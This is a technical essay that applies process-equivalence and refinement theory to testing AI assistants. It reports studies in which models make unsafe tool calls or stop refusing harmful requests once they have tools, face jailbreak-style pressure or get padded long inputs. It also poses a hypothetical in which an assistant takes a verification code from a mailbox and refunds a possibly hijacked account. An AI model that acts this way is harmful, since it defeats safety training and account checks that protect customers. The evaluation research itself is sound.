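The examples are short formulas. The system $ab$ does $a$, then $b$, and then stops. A plus sign marks a choice, so $a(b+c)$ does $a$ and can then do either $b$ or $c$. The system $ab+ac$ can do $a$ in two ways. One leads to a state where only $b$ is possible, and the other to a state where only $c$ is. In the shop, $a$ could be a customer's complaint, $b$ a refund and $c$ an exchange.

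### Traces and endings

The weakest tester watches a display that shows the name of the current action and writes down the sequence of names. If the machine gets stuck, the last name stays on the display, so the tester cannot tell whether that action is still going on.

This tester cannot separate $ab$ from $ab+a$, because both have the traces ⟨⟩, ⟨a⟩ and ⟨a, b⟩. But $ab+a$ can stop after $a$, whereas $ab$ can always go on to $b$. If the display goes blank when the machine has stopped for good, the tester can record "$a$, then the end" for $ab+a$ but never for $ab$. Van Glabbeek calls this record a completed trace.

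Reading an AI system's logs is trace observation. If a log shows a complaint but no refund, the system may have stopped there, or the logger may have stopped recording too early. To observe completed traces, the test software has to record why each run ended, and a run cut off by the time limit does not count as complete.

### Blocked actions

Completed traces do not separate $a(b+c)$ from $ab+ac$, because every finished run of either system is ⟨a, b⟩ or ⟨a, c⟩. The systems differ in when the choice between $b$ and $c$ happens. After the complaint ($a$), $a(b+c)$ can still continue with either a refund ($b$) or an exchange ($c$), but $ab+ac$ can continue with only one of them.

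Suppose the machine has a switch for each action, with which the tester can block it or leave it free. The tester lets $a$ happen and then leaves only $c$ free. The system $a(b+c)$ always does $c$. The system $ab+ac$ may have reached the state where only $b$ is possible, and then the display goes blank. The tester records the trace ⟨a⟩ with the refusal set $\{c\}$. In general, a system $p$ has the failure $(\sigma, X)$ if

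$$\exists q:\ p \xrightarrow{\sigma} q \ \text{ and }\ I(q) \cap X = \emptyset$$

where $I(q)$ is the menu of $q$, the set of actions it can do next.

A tester could hold back every refund call an AI assistant makes after the complaint and watch whether it arranges an exchange instead. The software must hold the calls silently, because an error message would give the assistant a new input to react to. Removing refunds from the list of tools at the start would change the prompt the assistant reads before it chooses. Returning an error or removing the tool would also be a reasonable test, but it would test the assistant in a different context.

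### Tests that report only success or failure

De Nicola and Hennessy introduced another way to compare systems in 1984. A test is a process that runs alongside the system and can signal success. A system *may* pass a test if some run reaches success, and it *must* pass if every run does. Two systems are testing equivalent if they *may* pass the same tests and *must* pass the same tests.

For the class of systems in van Glabbeek's paper, two systems are testing equivalent exactly when they have the same failures. One step of the argument uses the statement "$p$ after $\sigma$ must $X$", which means that every state $p$ can reach by $\sigma$ has at least one action of $X$ on its menu. The statement is false exactly when some such state has none of them, which is the definition of the failure $(\sigma, X)$. So a tester who sees only whether tests succeed can learn as much as one with switches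 and a display, given enough different tests.

The equivalence no longer holds once systems can run forever without finishing. Reeves and Streader show what a final result leaves out, using two processes with nearly the same shape as $ab+ac$ and $a(b+c)$. Both do $a$ and may then repeat an action $t$ forever. If they leave the loop, they do $b$. After $b$, process A can do only $c$ or only $d$, depending on which way it did $b$, while process B can do either.

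A test that tries $a$, $b$ and $c$ and takes part in the loop can fail on A because A gets stuck after $b$, and on B because B loops. Only a record of the steps distinguishes these runs. Reeves and Streader add that no other context would separate A and B by result alone. That is true if the context cannot block the loop, but a test that never offers $t$ would separate them, since B would then always succeed.

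An AI evaluation that scores runs as pass or fail and counts a timeout as a failure has the same weakness. If an agent sometimes repeats the same searches until time runs out, those failures can hide a different fault, such as getting stuck after charging the customer. Logs of the individual steps make it possible to tell the two faults apart.

### Menus

A tester with switches that block actions can see that a system will not do $c$, but cannot see everything the system was prepared to do. For example, $ab+ac+a(b+c)$ differs from $ab+ac$ by having an extra state after $a$ in which both $b$ and $c$ are possible. Blocking actions cannot reveal this state, because the state that allows only $b$ refuses everything the extra state refuses.

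Van Glabbeek's next machine has a lamp for every action. When the system is idle, the lamps light up for the actions it is ready to perform. After $a$, the lamps for $b$ and $c$ can light up together only in $ab+ac+a(b+c)$.

A language model's closest equivalent to these lamps is its list of probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). A tester who can read the list sees that the model might have written "exchange" in a run where it wrote "refund". A lamp shows only whether something is possible, so the tester also has to decide how small a probability counts as "off".

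More controls do not always place one tester above another. Let one tester read the menu once, at the end of a run, and let another have no lamps but be able to free more actions after the system stalls and then carry on. They face these two systems:

$$a(b+cd)+a(f+ce) \qquad\text{and}\qquad a(b+ce)+a(f+cd)$$

The menus after each trace are the same, so the tester with lamps finds no difference. The tester without lamps can let $a$ happen, see that the system refuses $b$, then unblock $c$ and see $c$ followed by $e$. Only the system on the left allows this, because on the right the branch that leads to $e$ would have accepted $b$. However, only the tester with lamps can distinguish $ab+ac$ from $ab+ac+a(b+c)$. Neither tester is stronger than the other, so the spectrum is not linearly ordered.

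### Saved states

All the observations so far follow a single run. In 2013, De Frutos Escrig, Gregorio Rodríguez and colleagues reorganised the spectrum around the difference between these linear observations and branching ones, which form a tree. They found that each of the main branching equivalences has its own family of weaker, linear equivalences.

To make branching observations, the tester needs to copy the machine mid-run. Van Glabbeek also describes an undo button, which returns the machine to an earlier stored state. Either control separates $abc+abd$ from $a(bc+bd)$. Both systems do $a$, then $b$, then $c$ or $d$, and their menus match at every step of every run. But the choice between $c$ and $d$ happens at $a$ in $abc+abd$ and at $b$ in $a(bc+bd)$. If the tester copies the machine after $a$, one copy of $a(bc+bd)$ may end with $c$ and another with $d$, while copies of $abc+abd$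 always end the same way.

Copying helps only a tester who can copy at the right moment and see enough of each copy. A tester who can copy but cannot see that a run has ended cannot distinguish $ab$ from $ab+a$, though even the blank display is enough to distinguish them.

Testers of AI systems use this power when they save a state and generate several continuations from it. The saved state has to be complete. If an agent has already changed a database, restoring the conversation but not the database creates a new situation, and the continuations no longer test the original one.

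### Every branch

Copies show what can happen from a state, but a tester who never sees some outcome cannot be sure that it is impossible. The strongest tester described here can explore every branch. Its equivalence is bisimulation. A relation $R$ between states is a bisimulation if, whenever $p\,R\,q$,

- for every step $p \xrightarrow{a} p'$ there is a step $q \xrightarrow{a} q'$ with $p'\,R\,q'$, and
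- for every step $q \xrightarrow{a} q'$ there is a step $p \xrightarrow{a} p'$ with $p'\,R\,q'$.

Two systems are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates their starting states.

The systems $abc+a(bc+b)$ and $a(bc+b)$ look the same to a tester with both copies and lamps, but they are not bisimilar. In the first, $a$ can lead to a state where $c$ is always possible after $b$. In the second, $a$ always leads to a state where the system may stop after $b$. If a tester makes a hundred copies after $a$ and sees $c$ follow $b$ in all of them, $a$ may have led to the state where $c$ is always possible after $b$, but the second system could produce the same results by chance.

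Robin Milner imagined that the weather determines which of several steps with the same name a process takes, and that the tester controls the weather. The tester can then run a copy of the process under every weather condition. Larsen and Skou instead gave each step a probability, so that a tester who repeats an experiment often enough can be nearly certain of having seen every branch. Bloom, Istrail and Meyer objected that this is an unrealistic amount of control, and that a tester who had it could see differences that bisimulation ignores, including differences in how likely each step is.

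AI testers have partial versions of both methods. If they run the model themselves, they can fix its random sampling seed, which amounts to choosing the weather. If they use the model through somebody else's service, they can usually only repeat the experiment. Probabilistic bisimulation and its distances deal with how closely repeated runs determine the probabilities and what a small difference in them means.

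According to de Frutos Escrig and colleagues, Tony Hoare designed the process language CSP to treat as many systems as possible as equal, while Milner's CCS treats systems as equal only where that seems essential.

### Deterministic systems need only traces

Every pair above contains at least one system in which the same trace can lead to different states. Without that feature, the extra powers reveal nothing. A system $p$ is deterministic if

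$$p \xrightarrow{\sigma} q \ \text{ and }\ p \xrightarrow{\sigma} r \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = r$$

Van Glabbeek credits David Park with observing in 1981 that all the equivalences in the spectrum coincide for deterministic systems. So two deterministic systems with the same traces are bisimilar.

To prove this, we relate two deterministic states $p$ and $q$ whenever they have the same traces. Suppose $p$ can do $a$ and reach $p'$. Then ⟨a⟩ is a trace of $p$ and hence of $q$, so $q$ can do $a$ and reach some $q'$. We still need to show that $p'$ and $q'$ have the same traces. If $\sigma$ is a trace of $p'$, then $a$ followed by $\sigma$ is a trace of $p$ and so of $q$. Since $q'$ is the only state that $q$ can reach by $a$, $\sigma$ must be a trace of $q'$. The same argument works in the opposite direction because $p$ is deterministic too. The relation is therefore a bisimulation, and none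 of the weaker testers can tell bisimilar systems apart.

For equal traces to guarantee bisimilarity, both systems must be deterministic. For example, $ab$ is deterministic and has the same traces as $ab+a$, but the two are not bisimilar. An evaluator with a deterministic specification usually does not know whether the product is also deterministic. In that case, another result in van Glabbeek's paper shows that the two are bisimilar if every trace of the product is a trace of the specification and, whenever the product can refuse a single action after some trace, the specification can refuse that action after the same trace.

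This is because the specification can be in only one state after any trace $\sigma$ of the product. If the product could do an action $b$ that this state does not allow, it would have an extra trace, and if it could refuse a $b$ that the state allows, it would have an extra refusal. So their menus always match, and pairing each state of the product with the specification's state after the same trace gives a bisimulation. An evaluator in this position who could make every such observation would need only to read logs and offer actions one at a time, without copies or lamps.

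A system can be deterministic by the definition above even if nobody can predict what it will do. Reeves and Streader discuss a robot that puts a coin into a vending machine and may press either of two buttons. The robot is deterministic by that definition because the trace records which button it pressed. It is not deterministic in Reeves and Streader's own sense, because nobody can predict which drink it will get, but for comparing systems it is enough that the trace reveals the state.

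### When the transcript is the whole state

A language model that samples its words resembles the robot. Its next word is random, but everybody can see the word once the model has written it. The following argument applies the idea behind Park's result to language models and probabilities, but it is not a theorem from the process literature.

Suppose a model $m$ has fixed weights and reads nothing except the visible transcript. Let $m(a \mid s)$ be the probability that it writes the token $a$ after the transcript $s$. Given the user's messages, the probability that the model writes its whole part of $s$ is a product over the tokens $a_i$ it wrote, each with the transcript $s_i$ that came before it:

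$$P_m(s) = \prod_i m(a_i \mid s_i) \qquad\text{so}\qquad m(a \mid s) = \frac{P_m(sa)}{P_m(s)} \ \text{ if } P_m(s) > 0$$

Suppose two such models give every transcript the same probability, whatever the user writes. By the second equation, they also give every next token the same probability after every transcript they can produce. Each step leads both models to the same new transcript, so their states match again. Saving the conversation and generating ten continuations therefore cannot reveal a difference between them.

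The conclusion requires exact probabilities in every context, which no evaluator has. It also covers only transcripts that the models could have produced. A tester who can write part of the assistant's reply may create a transcript that a model would never have produced on its own, and two models with equal $P_m$ can continue that transcript differently.

When assistants have hidden state, two of them can produce every visible transcript with the same probability and still behave differently when rerun from a saved state. Suppose an assistant called Early reads a complaint, tosses a fair coin in its hidden reasoning, asks for the order number, and then grants or declines the refund according to the coin. Another assistant, Late, asks for the order number before tossing the coin. Each visible transcript has the same probability for both assistants, since each gives refunds to half the customers.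 Save each assistant's full state just after it has asked for the order number, and run it twice from there with the same customer reply. Early makes the same decision both times, while Late makes different decisions with probability $2 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$.

A customer with a "regenerate" button can exploit this difference by pressing it until Late grants the refund. This doesn't work with Early as long as the button keeps the hidden reasoning. If the button restores only the visible messages and Early tosses its coin again, the two assistants behave alike. The tester therefore has to know exactly what a saved state contains.

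A system can also have hidden state outside its reasoning. A service may assign each conversation to one of two models for its duration. An assistant may remember something from an earlier session, or a payment tool may have put a hold on the customer's account. In each case, the same visible transcript can correspond to several states of the system. An evaluator can remove this ambiguity by logging the reasoning, the memory, the choice of model and the state of the tools, provided that this record determines everything the system's next step depends on.

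### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Even a model whose transcript is its whole state can pass a test of single steps but fail one that compares its states. In the best-known demonstration, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride was recorded as its origin and destination, then each turn as a compass direction, then an end marker. The true street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. It is a deterministic system because the origin and the turns so far fix where the taxi is.

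They built three sets of training data. One contained the shortest paths between real pick-up and drop-off points, another the paths that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and the third random walks. The sets ranged from 2.9 million to 91 million rides, and the models they analysed had 89 million or 1.5 billion parameters.

The models passed the usual tests of whether they had learned the map. The turn the model rated most likely was legal after almost every partial ride in the test data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. Given a new origin and destination, the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

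Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treated equal states as equal, a test they call compression. They took two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, and checked whether the model accepted the same continuations after both. A model accepted a continuation if it gave every step a probability above 0.01. In the opposite test, distinction, they took two routes that led to different states and looked for the continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also accepted after the first route but not after the second.

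Finally, they forced detours. At each turn, with some fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model carry on, making sure that a route to the destination still existed.

| Training data | Top next turn legal | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid rides, no detours | Valid rides, 1% detours | Valid rides, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
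| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The scores of 1.00 for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. The model trained on random walks did much better than the others, and still completed 74% of rides when 75% of its turns were detours. When the researchers made each detour the legal turn that the model rated least likely, it completed only 51%.

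They also drew the map that best fitted each model's rides. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct rides at the model's own error rate. The map drawn from those rides was much closer to the real one.

A score near 1.00 on single steps is weak evidence because different states often allow the same next step. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random doesn't track the board at all, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its next move is legal in more than 99% of board states. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, guarantees that for any two different states, some sequence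 of moves is legal from one but not the other, though that sequence may be long.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model whose possible next steps are exactly right after every valid history has recovered the whole map, much as equal traces are enough to show that two deterministic systems are equivalent. Their single-step test was weaker than this condition because it checked only the model's top-ranked turn, rather than all the turns it allowed, and used only histories from ordinary rides. Detours led to histories that ordinary rides seldom contain.

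The large language models tested had similar gaps when they had to work out how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating completely, but scored 0.21 on compression, which tests whether a model treats two different sets of clues alike when they leave the same arrangements open. These models are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

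### Later tests of the same kind

Researchers have since improved the taxi models by changing the training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a new training objective gave a more consistent internal map on the same rides. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), training models to predict several tokens at once raised compression but slightly lowered distinction. A model that treats more histories as equal can more easily merge some that differ. A further change to the training raised compression again without lowering distinction.

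Compression can also be high because different histories lead the model to accept the same wrong continuations. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a small street-navigation model already scored 0.404 on compression after 200 training steps, although it stayed on real streets in only 1.8% of the rides in a stress test. An evaluator who uses compression therefore also has to check that the shared continuations are correct.

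*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) retrains the system, which none of van Glabbeek's machines allows an observer to do. It repeatedly fits a model to small artificial datasets that are consistent with some theory of the world, then checks whether the model extends them in line with that theory.

The threshold of 0.01 is a weak point of the taxi study, because a different threshold would change which continuations count as accepted. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid needing a threshold by looking for a single illegal move. They trained 24 models on chess games and had an adversary play white against each one. The adversary always picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. It wins if the model then makes an illegal move.

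All 24 models made illegal moves. For one of them, trained to predict the next token on ten million random games, the rate depended heavily on the opponent. When white played the legal moves that the model rated most likely, the model made an illegal move in 17% of games. It did so in 67% of games against random legal moves and in 97% against the adversary. Balogh and Jelasity also tried an adversary that chose moves to confuse a probe reading the board position from inside the model. This led to an illegal move in 54% of games, less often than random play did, and they conclude that in most of their models the position the probe reads does not cause the next move.

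In all these chess tests, the tester recorded a list of moves. That list was also the only information the model had, so copying the model mid-game would have added nothing. Choosing the moves better, however, exposed faults that ordinary play had mostly missed.

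## What happens when the deployed system gains new actions?

The taxi and chess models had the same set of moves available in every test. A deployed assistant often gains new actions after testing, for example when a shop connects it to email. The earlier results come from a system that could neither read nor send email, so the shop has to work out which of them still hold.

Boiten examines this problem for ordinary software, using an example from Carroll Morgan. A priority queue lets users add numbers and remove the smallest. Its specification keeps the numbers in a bag, an unordered collection that can contain duplicates, and has two operations, *in* and *out*. The implementation keeps the numbers in a list and has three operations. *In* adds a number to the end of the list, *sort* puts the list in order, and *out* removes the first number, but only if the list is sorted. After a user adds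 5 and then 3, the list is ⟨5, 3⟩, and *out* is unavailable until *sort* has run.

If the implementation merged *sort* and *out* into one operation, it would refine the specification under most refinement relations. But a bag has no order, so the specification can't express what a separate *sort* does, and the new *out* does only part of what the original did. If the two operations stay separate, whether the implementation still refines the specification depends on what kind of addition *sort* is and on which refinement relation the designer uses.

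### Four ways to add an action

Trace refinement requires only consistency, which means that the new system may do only what the old one could have done. Failures refinement also requires enabledness, which means that whatever was available must stay available. Refinement in the specification language Z usually requires enabledness too, but it relaxes consistency by requiring an operation to agree with its old version only in states where the old version was available. Boiten's results for these three relations follow.

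| Change | Traces | Z | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an operation that has no counterpart | No | Yes | No |
| Split an operation into alternatives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add an invisible operation that cannot repeat forever, and check it on its own | Yes | No | No |
| Add an invisible operation, and check it together with the visible ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carry out an operation as a sequence of steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |

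In Z, a designer can add an operation without breaking refinement. A missing operation counts as one that was never available, so adding it contradicts nothing in the old specification, and each old operation keeps its own guarantee. Trace and failures refinement do not allow the addition, because a run that contains the new operation matches no run of the old system.

Splitting an operation into more specific ones is safer. For example, "move" on a grid might become "move north", "move east" and so on. If the designer records which old operation each new one came from, replacing the new names in any run with the old ones gives a run the old system could have produced. A shop could similarly split *refund* into a refund to the customer's card and a refund as store credit.

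*Sort* is invisible in the specification, since it changes the list but leaves the same numbers in the bag. Deleting every *sort* from a run of the implementation gives a run that the specification allows, so trace refinement holds. Enabledness causes two problems. First, the specification allows *out* whenever the bag contains a number, but the implementation does not allow it when the list is ⟨5, 3⟩. Second, *sort* corresponds to doing nothing in the specification, which is always possible, so enabledness requires *sort* to be possible in every state, including just after a *sort*. *Sort* can then repeat forever, which designers usually do not allow for invisible operations.

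The solution is to treat *sort* as an internal step that the system takes by itself. The designer then compares the original *out* with any number of *sort* steps followed by the new *out*, and lets *sort* run only on unsorted lists. This works even under failures refinement, if we assume that the system will eventually take an internal step when it needs one to make progress.

A designer can also implement one operation as a sequence of steps that all have equal status. Boiten mentions a watch on which "reset time" becomes a series of presses on two buttons. Complete sequences correspond to operations of the specification, but the designer still has to decide what else may happen partway through a sequence.

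The classification also fits AI systems, which Boiten does not discuss. At interface 2, where the shop records every tool call, an email tool is an operation with no counterpart, and even trace refinement fails. At interface 1, the shop records only messages, so an email call is as invisible as *sort*. The call is harmless there only if the assistant's state afterwards corresponds to its state before. Reading an email usually breaks that correspondence because it gives the assistant new information.

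### The state that no test reached

Z lets designers add operations freely, which Boiten considers risky because of unstated invariants. An invariant is a fact that holds in every state the system can reach. Designers write some invariants into the specification, and a new operation has to respect those. Others are unstated and hold only because the starting state satisfies them and every existing operation happens to preserve them. A new operation may break one of these and so make new states reachable. Testing and model checking explore the states reachable from the starting state, so earlier results don't cover the new states.

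Suppose a version of the queue sorts the list every time a number goes in. Because the list is then always sorted, a programmer might leave out the check in *out* as a waste of time. Boiten's example also includes a deliberately useless operation, *cycle*, which moves the first number to the end of the list. If a later version adds *cycle*, the list ⟨3, 5⟩ can become ⟨5, 3⟩, and *out* then returns 5 instead of 3, even though the code for *in* and *out* has not changed. Testers could have run the old version for years without meeting an unsorted list. Somebody who tried to prove that *out* works on every list would have noticed the problem before *cycle* existed.

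Suppose the shop using the refund assistant checks a customer's identity by emailing a code to the address on the account. The customer types the code into the chat, the assistant enters it, and the payment service will then accept a refund command. In every test at interface 2, refunds happen only after the assistant enters a correct code, and the person who typed the code could read the account holder's email.

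The shop then adds an email tool so that the assistant can send receipts. The tool can also read the mailbox the shop uses to send messages, including the codes. A customer writes that the code never arrived. The assistant finds it in the sent folder, enters it and issues the refund, even though the customer may have broken into the account.

Every old action still works as it did in the tests, because a correct code still unlocks the refund. The tests relied on an unstated invariant, that the assistant has a code only if the customer has typed it. All the old actions preserved this invariant, so no test reached a state in which the assistant had a code the customer didn't know.

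Rerunning the old tests with the email tool connected would expose the fault only if one of the simulated customers claimed not to have received the code. The shop could do better by listing the assumptions behind its tests and checking whether the new tool can break any of them. It could also start some tests in states that the old assistant could never reach, such as a conversation in which the assistant already has the code. The easiest solution here is to give the assistant a tool that can send email but not read it.

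### Blocking the new action

A shop might hope to keep the old guarantee for customers who have no use for email. Reeves and Streader, in *Feature Refinement*, work out when a guarantee of this kind holds. Their example is a buffer that holds one item and has two operations, *in* and *out*. A new version adds *delete*, which shuts the buffer down. Many definitions of refinement reject the new version, but a program that never calls *delete* cannot tell the two apart. Reeves and Streader therefore limit the guarantee to programs that avoid a set $D$ of new operations. For an old system $A$ and a new system $C$, leaving aside invisible steps, the condition is

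$$\text{traces}(C \text{ with } D \text{ blocked}) \subseteq \text{traces}(A)$$

Blocking an operation prevents it from happening, whereas hiding it lets it happen unseen. If *delete* is blocked, the new buffer behaves exactly like the old one. If *delete* is hidden, the old buffer could still have produced every visible trace, but the new buffer may shut down at any moment, so an item that went in may never come out.

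*Delete* runs only when the calling program uses it, but the language model can use the email tool even if the customer never mentions email. To get the guarantee, the shop therefore has to block the tool itself, for example with a program between the assistant and the mail server. Even then, the prompt may contain a description of the tool, and this new text can change what the assistant writes.

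In one of their three set-ups, Cartagena and Teixeira used software that blocked forbidden calls, returned a denial to the model and removed personal data from tool results. They found no sign that the six models attempted fewer forbidden calls, though the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about ten percentage points. However, under a neutral system prompt, the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and then revealed personal data fell by 6 to 31 points.

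### The same request with and without tools

Connecting a tool gives the model a new action, adds a description of the tool to its prompt, and makes the conversation longer by including the results of its calls. If the model then behaves worse, any of these changes could be the cause.

Gupta and colleagues gave each of five open models 384 sets of matched requests. Each set presented a request in three ways: in plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus the kind of pressure that people use to get around a model's safety training. In plain chat, the models declined between 44% and 76% of the requests. How often a model declined in chat was a poor guide to what it did with tools. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B declined almost equally often in chat, but Llama made an unsafe tool call on 23% of the requests it had declined, and Qwen did so on 52%.

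The added pressure made little difference except for Qwen, whose rate rose to 66%. Compared with a neutral prompt, a safety reminder in the system prompt lowered every model's rate, from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

Gupta and colleagues also measured a signal inside each model that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The signal was weaker with tools than in plain chat in four of the five models, and a weak signal predicted an unsafe call in all five. Restoring it to its plain-chat level eliminated between 13% and 34% of the unsafe calls in four models, and 90% in Gemma. Most of these runs became safe because the model made no call. Of the calls the models still made, at least 80% were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts.

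The prompts with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording could explain part of the gap. Cartagena and Teixeira provide some evidence on this, because half of their prompts named the tools and half described only the goal. Naming the tools made a significant difference for one of their six models, GPT-5.2, which avoided forbidden calls about ten percentage points less often when the prompt named them. Their study cannot show the effect of adding tools, because tools were available in every run, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as testing each request both in chat and with tools.

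Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*. They gave 11 models harmful requests paired with images, such as a photograph of a pickpocket at work with a question about how to do the same. In one condition, the models answered directly. In the other, they could first use tools to zoom in, label objects, read text in the image or run code on it. None of these tools can do the requested harm, and the graders marked only the final written answer in both conditions.

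All 11 models failed to decline more often when they had tools than when they didn't, by 5.7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 13.6% to 18.1%. Z refinement allows new operations only if the old ones keep their behaviour. Here the old operation, writing an answer, got worse when the models gained largely unrelated tools.

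To find the cause, Takehi and colleagues varied the instructions and the tools separately in five of the models. Adding tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 points with short instructions and 4.2 with detailed ones, while the style of the instructions changed it by at most half a point. They also replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image. The failure rate was 34.0% with the real tool and 34.2% with the fake one, so what the tool showed the models does not seem to matter much.

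Takehi and colleagues suspect that the harmful request gets lost as tool results pile up. Among requests that a model had declined without tools, failures were close to zero when it made no calls and rose with each further call. But the models controlled how many calls they made. A model that is already going to help will probably make more calls than one that is about to decline, so the extra calls may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. Repeating the request and the image just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average. This fits the explanation, although a reminder might help for other reasons. The fake zoom tool doesn't show whether the explanation is right, because it also makes the input longer.

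A model's decision to call a tool is still connected to its decision to decline in words. *Before Retrieval Begins* gave seven small open models 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a relevant web page that the model could fetch. In about a third of the runs in which they fetched the page, the models also declined the request in writing. But training a model to decline the same requests in plain text, without tools, also made it fetch fewer pages for them in three of the training set-ups. In all three, the model remained willing to use the tool for harmless requests. The training carried over only in part, since some unsafe calls remained.

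Counting only tool calls can also mislead. In the same study, Mistral-7B fetched the page for 8% of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models. But it often answered from memory instead, and 67% of its responses were harmful overall.

### When one action becomes a sequence

A deployed system may also do in several steps what the tested system did in one. Rensink and Gorrieri's *Action Refinement as an Implementation Relation* starts from a well-known difficulty with this. Suppose a customer asks for a refund and also changes the bank account on file. If the refund is a single action, it happens either before or after the account change. A system that handles the two in parallel then behaves the same as one that picks an order and finishes the first before starting the second.

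Now split the refund into *check* and *pay*. The system that picks an order still finishes the refund before it changes the account, or the other way round. The system that works side by side can also produce

$$\langle \text{check},\ \text{change account},\ \text{pay} \rangle$$

and send the money to an account that nobody has checked. The two systems were equivalent at the coarse interface and are not at the finer one.

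Earlier theories built the implementation by replacing each coarse action with its detailed steps, so a specification had only one possible implementation. Rensink and Gorrieri instead define a relation between a coarse specification and the detailed systems that implement it, and they allow one specification to have several non-equivalent implementations. Under this relation, both versions of the refund system count as implementations, including the one that can pay an unchecked account. A shop that wants to prevent such payments has to forbid them separately.

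They also show that splitting actions into steps can make a system get stuck. Suppose the assistant is ready to make a refund or give up, and the warehouse is ready to make an exchange or give up. Refunds and exchanges need both of them, so both give up and the case ends. But if refunds and exchanges both begin with *open a case*, the two can take that step together. The assistant then waits to continue a refund and the warehouse waits to continue an exchange, so neither can proceed. Rensink and Gorrieri rule this out by requiring the detailed versions of different actions to be distinct.

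Sometimes a designer discovers the need for finer actions only when the system has to do something new. Reeves and Streader (2005) describe a process whose actions are adequate until someone adds a use case that no process in CSP or CCS can satisfy. Designers usually rewrite the specification informally with different actions. Vertical refinement, the move between levels that Reeves and Streader later described with embeddings and projections, gives designers a formal way to do this.

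Testers face a similar translation problem. A test from a coarse specification may contain the single step "request a refund", while the real system requires an order number, a reason and a confirmation. In *Action Refinement in Conformance Testing* (2005), van der Bijl, Rensink and Tretmans translate such tests automatically, because rewriting the specification by hand takes time and introduces mistakes. They treat the simple case where a sequence of inputs replaces one input. They also work out when a complete test suite, one that catches every faulty system in the admissible class, remains complete after translation.

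A later report, *Atomic Action Refinement in Model Based Testing* (2007), lets almost any behaviour replace a coarse action, provided that no other action interferes before that behaviour finishes. Tests translated this way would therefore never change the bank account between *check* and *pay*. The method only translates existing tests, so it would produce none for an email tool that the coarse specification did not mention.

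### One request over several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar translation to language models, though apparently without the testing literature in mind. It splits instructions from ordinary single-question benchmarks into pieces. In one example, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out when he will have 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long before Jay is ready, then reveals the other facts one message at a time. By the end, the model has the same information as in the original question.

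Laban and colleagues compared 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The average score fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the divided one. Models scored lower with the divided instruction even though they could try several times, with the conversation ending as soon as they gave a correct answer. The researchers checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that simulation errors had counted against the model in fewer than 2%.

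The same drop appeared in conversations of only two turns, so long inputs cannot be the main cause. Laban and colleagues found that the models often guessed the missing facts, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it. A model that has not yet been told about the melting might answer "three hours" and keep that answer, although the correct one is five. The theory of action refinement in testing assumes that nothing interferes until the whole sequence of inputs has arrived. That assumption fails here because the model's early answer becomes part of the conversation before the remaining inputs arrive.

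Laban and colleagues also ran the same tasks repeatedly and compared the best and worst runs. With divided instructions, the best runs were only slightly worse than with a single question, but the gap between best and worst grew a lot. An embedding guarantees only that a model can still solve the task when the whole question comes at once. Dividing the instructions creates new contexts, and the single-question test provided no evidence about them.

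Two later papers support the view that the ability is still there. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to models misunderstanding what the user wants, and reduces it by correcting that misunderstanding. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) trains models on divided questions, using their own answers to the complete versions. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached between 92% and 100% of their performance on the complete questions. The models that Laban and colleagues tested are now old, but Chen and colleagues report that frontier models still had the gap in 2026.

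### Longer inputs with the same actions

Measuring the effect of context length alone requires keeping the tools and the task fixed. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Refusals Fail* with AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless tasks that require several tool calls. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, such as random tokens, fiction or encyclopedia articles, and used only tasks that all four of their models could solve without padding.

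With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% without padding to about 10% or 40% at 200,000 tokens (the paper gives both figures). GPT-5 still refused most harmful tasks. Because the rates moved in different directions, no single correction could predict results on long inputs from results on short ones.

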